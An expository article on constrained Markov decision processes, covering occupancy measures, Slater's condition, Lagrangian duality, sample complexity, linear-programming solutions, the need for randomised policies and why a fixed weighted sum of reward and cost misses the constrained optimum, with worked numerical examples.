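# Sample complexity of constrained Markov decision processes and the limits of a fixed weighted sum of reward and cost

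## The problem: the most reward within a cost budget

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) models a decision-maker who acts repeatedly under uncertainty and wants as much reward as possible while keeping the expected total of some cost within a budget. It extends the ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model in reinforcement learning, which considers only reward. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) uses driving as an example. The driver wants to arrive, but also to stay on the road, under the speed limit and clear of other cars. A CMDP leaves the reward unchanged and limits the expected cost, rather than combining the two into a single score. This suits people who know what limit they want but could not say how many minutes of travel time a speeding offence is worth.

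A learner that has a complete description of the environment can compute the best policy. Otherwise, it must first gather data, and theorists call the amount of data that suffices the sample complexity.

### States, actions and totals

An MDP has S possible states and A possible actions. A state describes the current situation. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a self-driving vehicle's position, where the action is a direction of movement, and a patient's health, where the action is a choice of medication. At each step, the decision-maker observes the state s and picks an action a. The decision-maker then receives a reward r(s, a) and incurs a cost c(s, a), both between 0 and 1, and the environment moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that these transition probabilities depend only on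 the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

A policy π is a rule that chooses action a in state s with probability π(a | s). A deterministic policy always chooses the same action in a given state, while a stochastic policy can choose randomly among several.

Theorists add up rewards in two ways. In the discounted form the process runs for ever, and a reward t steps ahead counts with weight γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1:

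R(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Here E denotes the expectation over the random starting state, the policy's random choices and the random transitions. The expected total cost C(π) is the same expression with c in place of r. Since no reward exceeds 1, R(π) is at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), which is called the effective horizon. For γ = 0.99 it is 100, and a reward's weight halves after about 69 steps.

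In the episodic form, the process restarts after every H steps, and the learner goes through K such episodes. The total reward and cost are then undiscounted sums between 0 and H, and the policy may depend on how many steps remain.

The budget has to be on the same scale as the total it limits, as *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) points out. It is easy to get this wrong because discounted and undiscounted totals are often used together. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discounts the reward but not the cost in the same problem. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) use simulated robot tasks that last up to 1,000 steps, with a budget of 25 on the undiscounted episode cost, while the learning programs train their value estimates on discounted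 totals. If a cost of 25 accrues evenly over 1,000 steps, or 0.025 per step, its discounted total is only 2.5 when γ = 0.99, so using 25 as the budget in a discounted constraint would make the constraint ten times looser.

### The constrained problem and a two-action example

With b for the budget, the constrained problem reads:

maximise R(π) over all policies π, subject to C(π) ≤ b

A policy that satisfies the inequality is feasible. For the driver, r might measure progress towards the destination, and c might be 1 for every second spent above the speed limit. With b = 20 and no discounting, the best policy is the one that makes the most progress among those that speed for at most twenty seconds per trip on average. A problem can have several costs, each with its own budget, but the main difficulties arise even with one.

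Notation varies between papers. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) gives each action a "constraint reward" g and requires its expected discounted total to be at least a threshold β. Setting c = 1 − g converts this to the form above. The discounted total of g is then 1/(1−γ) − C(π), so the constraint becomes C(π) ≤ 1/(1−γ) − β. Efroni and colleagues also put an upper limit on cost, but they minimise a main cost instead of maximising a reward, which changes only the sign.

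The smallest example in which reward and cost conflict has one state, one step per episode and two actions. "Fast" has reward 1 and cost 1, "safe" has reward 0 and cost 0, and the budget is 0.3. A policy is defined by the probability p of choosing fast. Its expected reward and expected cost both equal p, so it is feasible when p ≤ 0.3. The best feasible policy has p = 0.3, so it randomises between the two actions, as optimal policies in CMDPs sometimes must.

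### Occupancy measures

The constrained problem is hard to handle directly because R(π) contains products of the policy's probabilities. Suppose a driver joins the motorway with probability p and, once there, overtakes with probability q. Overtaking earns a reward of 1, and nothing else earns a reward. The expected reward is pq, because the first choice affects how often the driver faces the second.

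The occupancy measure gets round this by describing a policy through how often it ends up doing each thing. For every state-action pair it gives the expected discounted frequency of visits:

d(s, a) = (1−γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The factor 1−γ makes these frequencies add up to 1. Two lines then connect d to the expected total reward:

(1−γ) R(π) = (1−γ) Σₜ γᵗ Σₛₐ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) r(s, a)

= Σₛₐ d(s, a) r(s, a)

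The first line expands the expectation step by step, and the second groups the terms that multiply r(s, a). Replacing r with c gives (1−γ) C(π) = Σₛₐ d(s, a) c(s, a). The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* contains this derivation. Efroni and colleagues prove the episodic version, in which each step of the episode has its own table of visit probabilities and the factor 1−γ drops out. For the driver on the motorway, the episodic frequency of overtaking is pq, so the expected reward is pq × 1.

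Reward and cost are therefore both linear in d. If two policies have occupancy measures d₁ and d₂, a policy whose occupancy measure is the average of the two has the average of their rewards and the average of their costs. In the two-action example, d is the pair (p, 1−p), so the linearity is easy to see. Much of the theory of CMDPs depends on this property.

### Room inside the budget, and a price on cost

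Some budgets are comfortable and others barely attainable. The Slater constant ζ measures the difference. It is the budget minus the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve:

ζ = b − min C(π), with the minimum over all policies π

In the two-action example, always choosing safe gives the lowest expected cost, 0, so ζ = 0.3 − 0 = 0.3. If safe had a cost of 0.25, ζ would be only 0.05 under the same budget. Finding the lowest achievable cost means solving an ordinary MDP with −c as the reward.

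When ζ is positive, some policy has an expected cost below the budget, which is called Slater's condition. For problems with several costs, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) specifies that a single policy must satisfy every constraint with strict inequality. When ζ is 0, every feasible policy has an expected cost exactly equal to the budget, and when ζ is negative, no policy is feasible. Vaswani and colleagues describe ζ as a measure of the size of the feasible region and of the difficulty of the problem. Intuitively, a learner that knows every policy's expected cost to within 0.1 can certify a policy as feasible when ζ is 0.3, but may be unable to certify any when ζ is 0.05.

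A second tool turns the constraint into a price. The Lagrangian of the problem is

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ (C(π) − b), with λ ≥ 0

Each unit of expected cost above the budget lowers the score L by the multiplier λ, and each unit below the budget raises it by λ. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* calls multipliers "conversion factors" that merge several rewards into one. For a fixed λ, the term λb is a constant, so maximising L over policies is an ordinary MDP with the single reward r − λc. In the two-action example, L = p − λ(p − 0.3), and the fast action's combined reward r − λc is 0.5 when λ = 0.5 and −1 when λ = 2.

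The Lagrangian encodes the constraint through a game in which an opponent sees the policy and then chooses λ to minimize L. If the policy is over budget, the opponent can make L arbitrarily low by raising λ. If the policy is within budget, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves L equal to R(π). The policy that achieves the highest L against this opponent therefore solves the constrained problem.

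If the opponent chooses the weight on cost first and the policy is chosen second, the result is the dual problem, and λ* denotes the opponent's best weight. Under Slater's condition, both orders of play give the same value, a standard result restated in *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026). But equal values do not guarantee the same solutions, so a policy that maximises reward minus λ* times cost may still fail to solve the constrained problem.

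### The budget limits an average

C(π) is an expectation, so the cost of a single episode may exceed b. In the two-action example, the budget is 0.3, but the optimal policy incurs a cost of 1 in three out of ten episodes on average. The only policy that never exceeds the budget always chooses safe, and its reward is 0.

Tetteh and Fleming illustrate the gap with a policy that incurs no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, within a budget of 25, but one episode in ten costs four times the budget. They found the same pattern in trained policies. On a simulated navigation task with that budget, a standard algorithm, Constrained Policy Optimization, reached a mean episode cost of 19, but the worst tenth of its episodes averaged 139. These figures come from three training runs, and the policies earned little reward. Most of the other algorithms in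 the comparison exceeded the budget even on average, so their high-cost episodes are weaker evidence of the gap.

How much the gap matters depends on what the cost represents. Liu, Yang and Vaswani (2025), in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model*, mention wireless sensor networks, where the aim is the highest bitrate under a limit on average power consumption. Limiting the average makes sense there because a period of high power use does little harm if a period of low use follows. The same reasoning does not apply to collisions, since a period without them does not undo an earlier one.

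For such cases, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues limit the largest cost along a trajectory. Constraining the maximum removes the linear structure that occupancy measures provide, and in their version of the problem, the optimal values of the constrained problem and its dual can differ even under Slater's condition.

### Samples, and how to read a bound

In most of this theory, the learner does not know P, the table of transition probabilities. Vaswani and colleagues assume that the learner knows r and c, on the grounds that estimating them does not affect the leading terms of the number of samples needed. A sample is then one observed transition from state s to state s′ after action a.

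A learner can collect samples from a simulator, which theorists call a generative model. Each time the learner queries a state-action pair, the simulator returns an independent random next state. The sample complexity is the number of queries. Liu and colleagues point to Atari games and to CARLA, a simulator for training autonomous vehicles, as settings where such a simulator exists.

Online learning is harder than learning with a simulator, because the learner can only act and observe what follows. K episodes of H steps yield KH samples, but the learner cannot directly choose which states they come from (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025, *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*). To find out how a car handles on an icy bridge, an online learner has to drive there first, whereas a learner with a simulator can query that situation directly. The costs an online learner incurs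 along the way are also real, including crashes that would harm nobody in a simulator.

For ordinary discounted MDPs with a simulator, Chi and colleagues give the number of samples needed as of the order

SA / ((1−γ)³ ε²)

Here ε is the shortfall in expected total reward that the user will tolerate, and the guarantee holds with probability at least 1−δ for a small δ that the user chooses. The formula amounts to 1/((1−γ)³ε²) queries for each of the SA state-action pairs. Halving ε quadruples the number of queries, as it does when one estimates any average by sampling.

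With 100 states, 5 actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, which is a tenth of the largest possible total, the formula gives 500 × 1,000 = 500,000 samples. Raising γ to 0.99 multiplies this by a thousand, but ε = 1 is then only a hundredth of the largest total. If the user keeps the error at a tenth, so that ε = 10, the number of samples rises only tenfold, to 5 million. Scale also matters when comparing papers, because theorists who normalise totals to lie between 0 and 1 would write the same bound as SA/((1−γ)ε²), which looks much smaller. Vaswani and colleagues had to put their bound and an earlier one by Bai and coworkers on a common scale before comparing them, because the earlier result uses the 0-to-1 scale.

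These bounds are useful for seeing how the need for data grows and for comparing problems, but the figures are not forecasts. O(·) means "at most this, up to a constant factor", Ω(·) means "at least this, up to a constant factor", and Θ(·) means both. A tilde, as in Õ(·), means that logarithmic factors are also omitted. In Chi and colleagues' theorem, the omitted logarithmic factor is log(SA/((1−γ)εδ)). With the first set of numbers and δ = 0.05, it is about 11.5, and the 500,000 must be multiplied by both this factor and a constant that the theorem doesn't specify.

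An upper bound comes from analyzing a particular algorithm, while a lower bound applies to every algorithm but only on the hardest instances. Chi and colleagues report a lower bound that matches the formula above up to logarithmic factors: for any S, A and γ, there is some MDP on which every algorithm needs at least that order of samples to guarantee accuracy ε. Easier problems may need far fewer. The two-action example has no next state to predict, so it needs samples only if the reward or cost of "fast" is unknown.

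## Computing the optimum when the model is known, and why it may have to randomise

A planner who knows the transition probabilities, rewards and costs can compute the best policy of a CMDP by linear programming, which maximises a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities. Standard software can solve linear programmes with many thousands of variables. Expected reward and cost are linear in the occupancy measure d, so the planner first solves for d and then computes the policy that produces it. Some learning algorithms solve the same programme with estimated transition probabilities.

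### The linear programme

Let μ(s) be the probability that the process starts in state s. The programme has one variable d(s, a) for each state-action pair:

maximise Σₛₐ d(s, a) r(s, a)

subject to

Σₐ d(s, a) = (1−γ) μ(s) + γ Σₛ′ₐ′ d(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′), for every state s

Σₛₐ d(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ (1−γ) b

d(s, a) ≥ 0, for every s and a

The objective equals (1−γ) R(π), and the budget constraint is C(π) ≤ b with both sides multiplied by 1−γ. The equations between them are the flow constraints. The left side of each is the total frequency of state s, and the right side adds the frequency of starting in s to the frequency of arriving there from each pair (s′, a′). Without these constraints, a solver could put all the frequency on the most rewarding pair, even if no policy could reach that pair so often. Summing them over all states gives Σ d = (1−γ) + γ Σ d, so the frequencies add up to 1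 without a separate constraint.

With 100 states and 5 actions, there are 500 variables, 100 flow constraints and one budget constraint. Each additional cost adds one more constraint. Efroni and colleagues give the episodic version, which has a separate set of variables for each step, so a problem with 50-step episodes would have 25,000 variables. Each flow constraint links the frequency of a state at one step to the frequencies at the step before.

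A division turns the solution into a policy:

π(a | s) = d(s, a) / Σₐ′ d(s, a′)

In the motorway example, the frequency of overtaking is pq and the frequency of being on the motorway is p, so dividing the first by the second gives q, the probability of overtaking once on the motorway. If a state has frequency 0, the process never visits it, so the policy can choose any action there.

For the two-action example, the programme maximises d(fast) subject to d(fast) + d(safe) = 1 and d(fast) ≤ 0.3. The solution is the policy found earlier, d(fast) = 0.3 and d(safe) = 0.7, with a reward of 0.3. A deterministic policy has d(fast) equal to 0 or 1. Always choosing fast exceeds the budget, so the best feasible deterministic policy earns 0. If the budget were 0.99, the stochastic optimum would earn 0.99, but the best deterministic policy would still earn 0.

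The programme works because one occupancy measure gives both the reward and the cost, which requires them to share a discount factor. If they don't, even deciding whether a feasible policy exists can be NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves the problem in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the input. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* cites a theorem by Eugene Feinberg that establishes this for problems with m states and 2m−1 constraints whose discount factors all differ.

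### Why memory does not raise the optimum

The policies so far are stationary, meaning that they depend only on the current state. The best stationary policy does as well in expectation as any policy that also uses the past, such as one that allows the driver to speed only after ten minutes below the limit. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives a short proof.

Take any policy π, with or without memory, and let d be its occupancy measure. Write d(s) for the total frequency of state s, and define a stationary policy by π′(a | s) = d(s, a)/d(s). The claim is that π′ has the same occupancy measure as π. The flow constraints hold for d however π chooses its actions, because they only describe how the process moves. Substituting d(s′, a′) = d(s′) π′(a′ | s′) into them gives

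d(s) = (1−γ) μ(s) + γ Σₛ′ₐ′ d(s′) π′(a′ | s′) P(s | s′, a′)

These are S equations in the S unknowns d(s), and the state frequencies of π′ satisfy them too. There is only one solution. If two solutions differed by e(s), subtracting one set of equations from the other would give Σ|e(s)| ≤ γ Σ|e(s)|, and since γ is below 1, every e(s) must be 0. So π′ visits each state as often as π does and takes each action there as often, which gives the two policies the same expected reward and cost.

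By the same argument, every non-negative solution of the flow constraints is the occupancy measure of some stationary policy, so these solutions are exactly the frequencies that policies can produce.

For example, suppose a policy in a one-state process with γ = 0.5 alternates between fast and safe, starting with fast. Its discounted frequency of fast is 0.5 × (1 + 0.25 + 0.0625 + …) = 2/3. A stationary policy that chooses fast with probability 2/3 at every step therefore has the same expected totals.

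### The optimum depends on where the process starts

An ordinary MDP has a deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state at once. A CMDP may not, and *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows this with two states, left and right. In the left state, the decision-maker can stay or move right. In the right state, staying is the only action. With the post's numbers rescaled to costs between 0 and 1, the rewards and costs are:

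| Action | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stay left | 0 | 0.5 |
| Move right | 1 | 1 |
| Stay right | 1 | 0 |

The budget is 0.5, and γ = 0, so only the first step counts. Let β be the probability of starting on the left and p the probability of staying there. Then

R = β(1−p) + (1−β) = 1 − βp

C = β(0.5p + 1 − p) = β(1 − p/2)

Reward falls as p rises, so the best policy uses the smallest p that meets the budget. When β is at most 0.5, that is p = 0. When β is above 0.5, setting C = 0.5 gives

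p = (2β−1)/β

The optimal probability of staying left is 1/3 for β = 0.6, 2/3 for β = 0.75 and 1 for β = 1. At β = 0.75 the optimal policy earns 0.5. Always moving right would cost 0.75, which is over budget, and always staying left earns only 0.25.

The best decision in the left state thus depends on how likely the process was to start in the right state. The right state costs nothing, so every start there leaves more of the average budget for starts on the left. This breaks Bellman's principle of optimality, by which the best decision in a state depends only on what can happen from that state onwards. Backward induction, the usual method for ordinary MDPs, relies on this principle when it finds the best action in every state at the last step, then at the step before, and so on. Efroni and colleagues point out that backward induction is not available for CMDPs for this reason. McMahan's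 *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) describes the obstacle as a circular dependency, since the value of a decision can depend on the costs of earlier decisions and of decisions on other branches.

A deployed policy can exceed its cost budget if the distribution of starting states changes, even when the states and actions stay the same. The optimal policy for β = 0.6 stays left with probability 1/3. If 90% of starts are on the left, its expected cost is 0.9 × 5/6 = 0.75, which is 50% over budget.

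### How few states need randomisation

If a problem with one constraint has a feasible policy, it also has an optimal policy that randomises in at most one state. In a large problem, such a policy is easier to inspect than one that randomises everywhere.

The feasible set of the linear programme is a polytope, a body with flat faces and corners, and at least one corner is optimal. At a corner, the number of non-zero variables is at most the number of independent constraints, not counting the constraints d(s, a) ≥ 0. This programme has S flow constraints and one budget constraint, so at most S + 1 of the frequencies are non-zero. If the process visits all S states, each needs at least one action with a non-zero frequency. At most one non-zero frequency is left over, so the policy mixes two actions in at most one state. States that the process never visits are left out of both counts. *On the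 Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) uses the same count to show that one randomised state is enough when the objective is a measure of risk instead of expected reward.

With K constraints, the same reasoning allows K extra actions. They might be spread over K states or all belong to one. The exact conditions vary with the way rewards add up:

- Ross (1989), in *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, proved the bound for long-run averages. The numbers of states and actions must be finite, and under every deterministic policy the process must settle into a single group of recurring states.
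- Feinberg and Shwartz (1996), in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, proved it for discounted totals. Their theorem also covers countably infinite state spaces, under continuity conditions on the transitions and rewards.

These theorems guarantee that some optimal policy randomises this little. When several policies tie for the best reward, others may randomise more.

Without a budget, the corners of the polytope are the occupancy measures of deterministic policies, as Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum (2008) recall in *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*. The budget constraint cuts the polytope and creates new corners between the old ones, which is where the randomisation comes from. In the two-action example, the polytope is a line segment from "always safe" to "always fast", and the budget cuts it at 0.3.

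A policy that randomises in only one state may still need a random draw every time the process returns to that state. Feinberg and Shwartz showed that a policy can avoid this by keeping track of time. For discounted problems, they found optimal policies that become deterministic and stationary after finitely many steps. Suppose the choice between fast and safe repeats for ever, with γ = 0.5, and the budget limits the frequency of fast to 0.3. The first three steps have weights 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. A policy can choose safe first, then fast, then fast with probability 0.4, and safe for ever after. The frequency of fast is then 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.3, with only one random draw.

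For long-run averages with a single constraint, the policy need not randomise if it may vary over time. Ross proved that a round-robin policy, which cycles through actions in fixed proportions, is optimal. In the repeated choice between fast and safe, such a policy could choose fast on three steps out of every ten.

The state can also supply the randomness. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) identifies a class of problems in which deterministic stationary policies are optimal because the transitions are atomless, meaning that no single next state has positive probability. For example, if the state includes a sensor reading spread evenly between 0 and 1 that affects nothing else, a policy can choose the fast action whenever the reading is below 0.3. This deterministic rule selects the fast action 30% of the time.

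### When the policy has to be deterministic

Some users cannot accept a policy that chooses actions at random. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* mentions a website that randomly selects what each customer sees, which makes it hard to explain the outcome or hold anyone accountable for it. Recording the random-number generator's seed makes the decision reproducible but doesn't give the customer a reason for it. McMahan adds the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random.

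Requiring one action per state makes the computation much harder. With 100 states and 5 actions, there are 5¹⁰⁰ (about 10⁷⁰) stationary deterministic policies. The linear programme no longer helps because the average of two deterministic policies is usually not deterministic. Feinberg (2000) proved in *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard.

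The proof starts from the NP-hard problem of deciding whether a network of one-way roads between N towns has a Hamiltonian cycle, which is a round trip that visits every town exactly once. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* turns this into a question about policies by making each town a state and each road out of it an action that leads with certainty to the next town. The process starts in town s₀. Leaving s₀ has a cost of 1, and leaving any other town has a cost of 0. Let γ = 0.5.

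A deterministic policy always takes the same road out of a given town, so if it first returns to s₀ after m steps, it repeats that loop for ever. Its total cost is then 1 + γᵐ + γ²ᵐ + … = 1/(1−γᵐ). If it never returns, the total is 1. A loop that returns to s₀ cannot pass through another town twice, because the policy would then repeat that smaller loop for ever. So a loop of N steps visits all N towns, and a Hamiltonian cycle exists exactly when some deterministic policy has a total cost of 1/(1−γᴺ).

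For three towns, the target is 1/(1−1/8) = 8/7. A loop of two towns has a total of 4/3, so a budget of 8/7 rules it out. A second budget, on the total of 1 − c, can require the total cost to be at least 8/7, which rules out policies that never return. An algorithm that decides whether some deterministic policy meets both budgets would therefore also decide whether a Hamiltonian cycle exists.

Randomisation removes the difficulty. A mixture that follows a two-town loop with probability 3/7 and a path that never returns with probability 4/7 has an expected cost of 3/7 × 4/3 + 4/7 × 1 = 8/7. It meets both budgets without making a round trip of all three towns, so we can no longer determine whether a Hamiltonian cycle exists by checking whether the budgets can be met.

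With a single constraint, checking feasibility is easy even for deterministic policies. Minimising the cost is an ordinary MDP problem, which has a deterministic solution, so it is enough to compare that solution's cost with the budget. Finding the best feasible deterministic policy is still NP-hard. Suppose that, in the network of towns, the reward equals the cost and the only constraint is the upper budget of 1/(1−γᴺ). The best deterministic policy then earns exactly that value if there is a Hamiltonian cycle, and 1 otherwise.

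Exact methods can find the best deterministic policy, but their running time can grow exponentially. One such method is a mixed-integer programme, which adds yes-or-no variables to the linear programme. McMahan found a polynomial-time approximation for problems with one constraint and episodes of fixed length. It produces a policy that stays within the budget and earns a reward within ε of the best deterministic policy's. This policy can use memory, so it may choose different actions on different visits to the same state.

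McMahan's algorithm reverses the problem by looking for the lowest-cost policy that earns at least a given reward v. Each state is paired with a demand, which is the expected reward the policy still has to earn. The policy picks an action and sets a demand for each possible next state, so that these demands average, weighted by probability, to the reward still needed after the action. Suppose the demand is 2, the chosen action earns 1, and two next states are equally likely. The next demands could then be 1 in both states, or 2 in one and 0 in the other. Once the demand is part of the state, decisions on different branches no longer depend on one another, and backward induction works again. The algorithm then selects the highest starting demand whose minimum cost is within the budget.

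There are too many demands to try them all, so the algorithm rounds them down to a grid. Since it rounds only rewards, the errors slightly reduce the policy's reward but never push its cost over the budget. The running time is on the order of H⁷S⁵A/ε³ for rewards of at most 1. With 10 steps, 100 states, 5 actions and ε = 1, this is 5 × 10¹⁷, before a constant factor. McMahan describes a faster variant, but the result is mainly of theoretical interest for problems of that size.

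With two or more constraints, even finding a feasible deterministic policy is NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm has to relax the budgets. McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, gives an algorithm whose policy earns at least as much as the best feasible deterministic policy and exceeds each budget by at most ε. Its running time is polynomial for any fixed number of constraints, but each extra constraint multiplies the bound by H⁶S⁴/ε³ when costs lie between 0 and 1. Some dependence of this kind is unavoidable, because McMahan also shows that meeting the budgets even to within ε is NP-hard if the number of constraints grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

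Both guarantees compare the result with the best deterministic policy, which may be far worse than the stochastic optimum, as in the two-action example.

### Randomising at each step or once per episode

Users who object to random choices during an episode can instead draw a deterministic policy at random at the start of each episode and follow it to the end. Denardo and colleagues show that such a mixture can match the optimum. With K constraints, a mixture of at most K + 1 deterministic policies is enough, and these can be ordered so that each differs from the next in only one state. With one constraint, this means at most two policies, which differ in only one state.

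The mixture's weights generally differ from the step-by-step probabilities. Suppose that a stochastic policy randomises only in state y. Denardo and colleagues give the weight of the deterministic policy that always takes action a in y as

d(y, a) / dₐ(y)

where d is the stochastic policy's occupancy measure and dₐ(y) is the frequency of y under the deterministic policy.

The example with left and right states can be reused with γ = 0.5 and every run starting on the left. A policy that stays left with probability 1/2 at each step is in the left state with frequency 0.5 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 2/3, so staying and moving each have frequency 1/3. A policy that always stays is in the left state with frequency 1, and one that moves at once is there with frequency 0.5. The weights are therefore (1/3)/1 = 1/3 for always staying and (1/3)/0.5 = 2/3 for moving at once.

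The two ways of randomising have the same occupancy measure, and so the same expected reward and cost, but they produce different episodes. The step-by-step policy eventually moves right with probability 1, while the mixture never moves in a third of its runs.

The difference also affects how costs vary across episodes. Suppose each episode has ten choices between fast and safe, with no discounting and a budget of 3 per episode. All three policies below have an expected reward of 3 and an expected cost of 3. The last policy depends on the number of steps remaining, which is allowed in an episodic problem.

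| Policy | Standard deviation of cost | Episodes over budget | Average excess in those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose fast with probability 0.3 at each step | 1.4 | 35% | 1.6 |
| Choose fast throughout with probability 0.3, otherwise safe throughout | 4.6 | 30% | 7 |
| Choose fast on the first three steps, then safe | 0 | 0% | – |

A single draw for the whole episode exceeds the budget slightly less often than step-by-step draws, but by much more. The gap widens with episode length because independent draws partly cancel out. With 1,000 steps and a budget of 300, the standard deviation of the total cost is about 14 for step-by-step draws and 458 for a single draw. The fixed schedule needs no randomisation because the budget is a whole number of fast steps. With a budget of 3.5, one step would have to be random, which the count of corners allows.

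The expected-cost constraint does not distinguish between these policies, so the choice should depend on who bears the cost. A single draw does little harm when costs even out over many episodes, as with power consumption. But if the cost is the risk to passengers on a particular trip, a single draw means that three trips in ten use the fast policy from start to finish.

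## Why the best fixed weight does not pick out the right policy

The linear programme requires the transition probabilities and a variable for every state-action pair. Scalarisation looks simpler because it involves choosing a weight λ, subtracting λ times the cost from the reward, and running an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on the result. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, mention that researchers have used hand-picked weights to teach humanoid robots complex movements, and that finding good weights takes a lot of time and computation. Even the optimal weight λ*, once found, does not generally pick out the policy that solves the constrained problem.

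### Sweeping the weight in the two-action example

The combined reward r − λc is 1 − λ for fast and 0 for safe. The best policy for the weighted sum therefore depends only on whether λ is below or above 1:

| Weight | Best policy for the weighted sum | Expected reward | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ below 1 | Always fast | 1 | 1 |
| λ = 1 | Every policy | Anything from 0 to 1 | Same as the reward |
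| λ above 1 | Always safe | 0 | 0 |

The constrained optimum, which chooses fast with probability 0.3, is not the single best policy at any weight. At λ = 1 it ties with every other policy. If an engineer trains one policy at each of twenty weights, none exactly 1, and keeps the best one within the budget, they will end up with "always safe" and a reward of 0.

A better tie-breaking rule cannot help unless it uses the budget. The optimal policy chooses fast with probability 0.1 when the budget is 0.1, and with probability 0.9 when the budget is 0.9. But λ* is 1 for both budgets, so the combined reward is also the same. A method that uses only the combined reward must therefore give the same answer to both problems, and that answer is wrong for at least one of them.

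### A weighted sum stops at corners

Suppose we plot every policy as a point, with its expected cost on the horizontal axis and its expected reward on the vertical axis. The occupancy measures form a polytope, and both coordinates are linear in the occupancy measure, so the achievable points form a convex polygon. Each corner of the polygon corresponds to a deterministic policy.

Policies with the same value of R − λC lie on a straight line with slope λ. The weighted sum is largest on the highest such line that still touches the polygon. For most slopes, this line touches the polygon only at a corner. It touches a whole edge only when λ equals the slope of that edge.

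The constrained problem instead selects the highest achievable point on or to the left of the vertical line C = b. If the budget binds, this point is where the line crosses the upper boundary of the polygon. The crossing is at a corner only if some corner has a cost of exactly b. Otherwise it is partway along an edge, where it can maximize a weighted sum only by tying with every other point on that edge.

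In the two-action example, the polygon is the line segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1), which has slope 1. Adding a third action, "cautious", with reward 0.5 and cost 0.2, turns it into a triangle. The edge from safe to cautious has slope 2.5, and the edge from cautious to fast has slope 0.625. As λ rises from 0, the best policy for the weighted sum switches from fast to cautious at 0.625, and from cautious to safe at 2.5. The best policy's cost is 1, 0.2 or 0, except when there is a tie. With a budget of 0.3, the constrained optimum chooses fast with probability 0.125 and cautious otherwise, for a reward of 0.5625.

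With the cautious action, a weight between 0.625 and 2.5 gives a feasible policy with a reward of 0.5, which is 0.0625 below the optimum. Without that action, the loss was 0.3. The loss from a fixed weight therefore depends on how long the edge is and where the budget crosses it. A problem with many states can have a huge number of corners, so the one nearest the budget may be close enough in practice, but this is not guaranteed.

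With several steps, the actions that tie at λ* have equal total combined rewards, though their immediate rewards can differ. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) shows how scalarisation fails in the example with left and right states, including a version with γ = 0.25 and a 7/9 probability of starting on the left. With costs rescaled as before, the budget on the discounted total is 2/3. The only optimal stationary policy stays left with probability 1/2 at each step, and λ* is 4. Staying left then has an immediate combined reward of 0 − 4 × 0.5 = −2, which is higher than the 1 − 4 = −3 for moving right. But staying for ever gives a discounted total of −2 × 4/3 = −8/3, and moving at once gives −3 followed by a reward of 1 at every later step, for the same discounted total of −3 + 1/3 = −8/3.

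### Strong duality, and why it holds

Let π* be the constrained optimum and R* its reward. For any λ ≥ 0, the highest value of the Lagrangian L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − b) over all policies π is at least R*, because π* is within the budget b and the penalty term therefore cannot lower its score. Every weight λ thus gives an upper bound on R*, and the dual problem is to find the weight that gives the lowest bound.

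In the two-action example, always choosing fast gives the highest value of L, 1 − 0.7λ, when λ is at most 1. Always choosing safe gives the highest value, 0.3λ, when λ is at least 1. The lowest bound is therefore 0.3, at λ = 1, which equals R*. This equality is called strong duality.

Paternain and colleagues prove that the two values are equal in a CMDP with bounded rewards that satisfies Slater's condition, even if states and actions are continuous. This is surprising at first because R(π) contains products of the policy's probabilities, and problems of that kind often have a gap between the two values. With a single constraint, the argument has three steps. Let V(b) be the best reward achievable with budget b.

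1. V is concave. Take an optimal policy for budget b₁ and another for budget b₂, and average their occupancy measures. By linearity, the resulting policy has the average of their rewards, and its cost is at most the average of the two budgets. The best reward at the average budget is therefore at least the average of V(b₁) and V(b₂).
2. A concave curve has a straight line that touches it at b and lies nowhere below it. Let λ* be the slope of this line. Slater's condition ensures that the curve continues to the left of b, so the line need not be vertical.
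3. Every policy π then satisfies R(π) ≤ V(C(π)) ≤ R* + λ*(C(π) − b). Moving the last term to the left gives L(π, λ*) ≤ R*. Since the highest value of L is also at least R*, the two are equal.

The first step relies on occupancy measures because averaging two policies' action probabilities does not generally average their rewards. For finite problems, linear programming theory gives the same equality without Slater's condition, as long as some policy is feasible.

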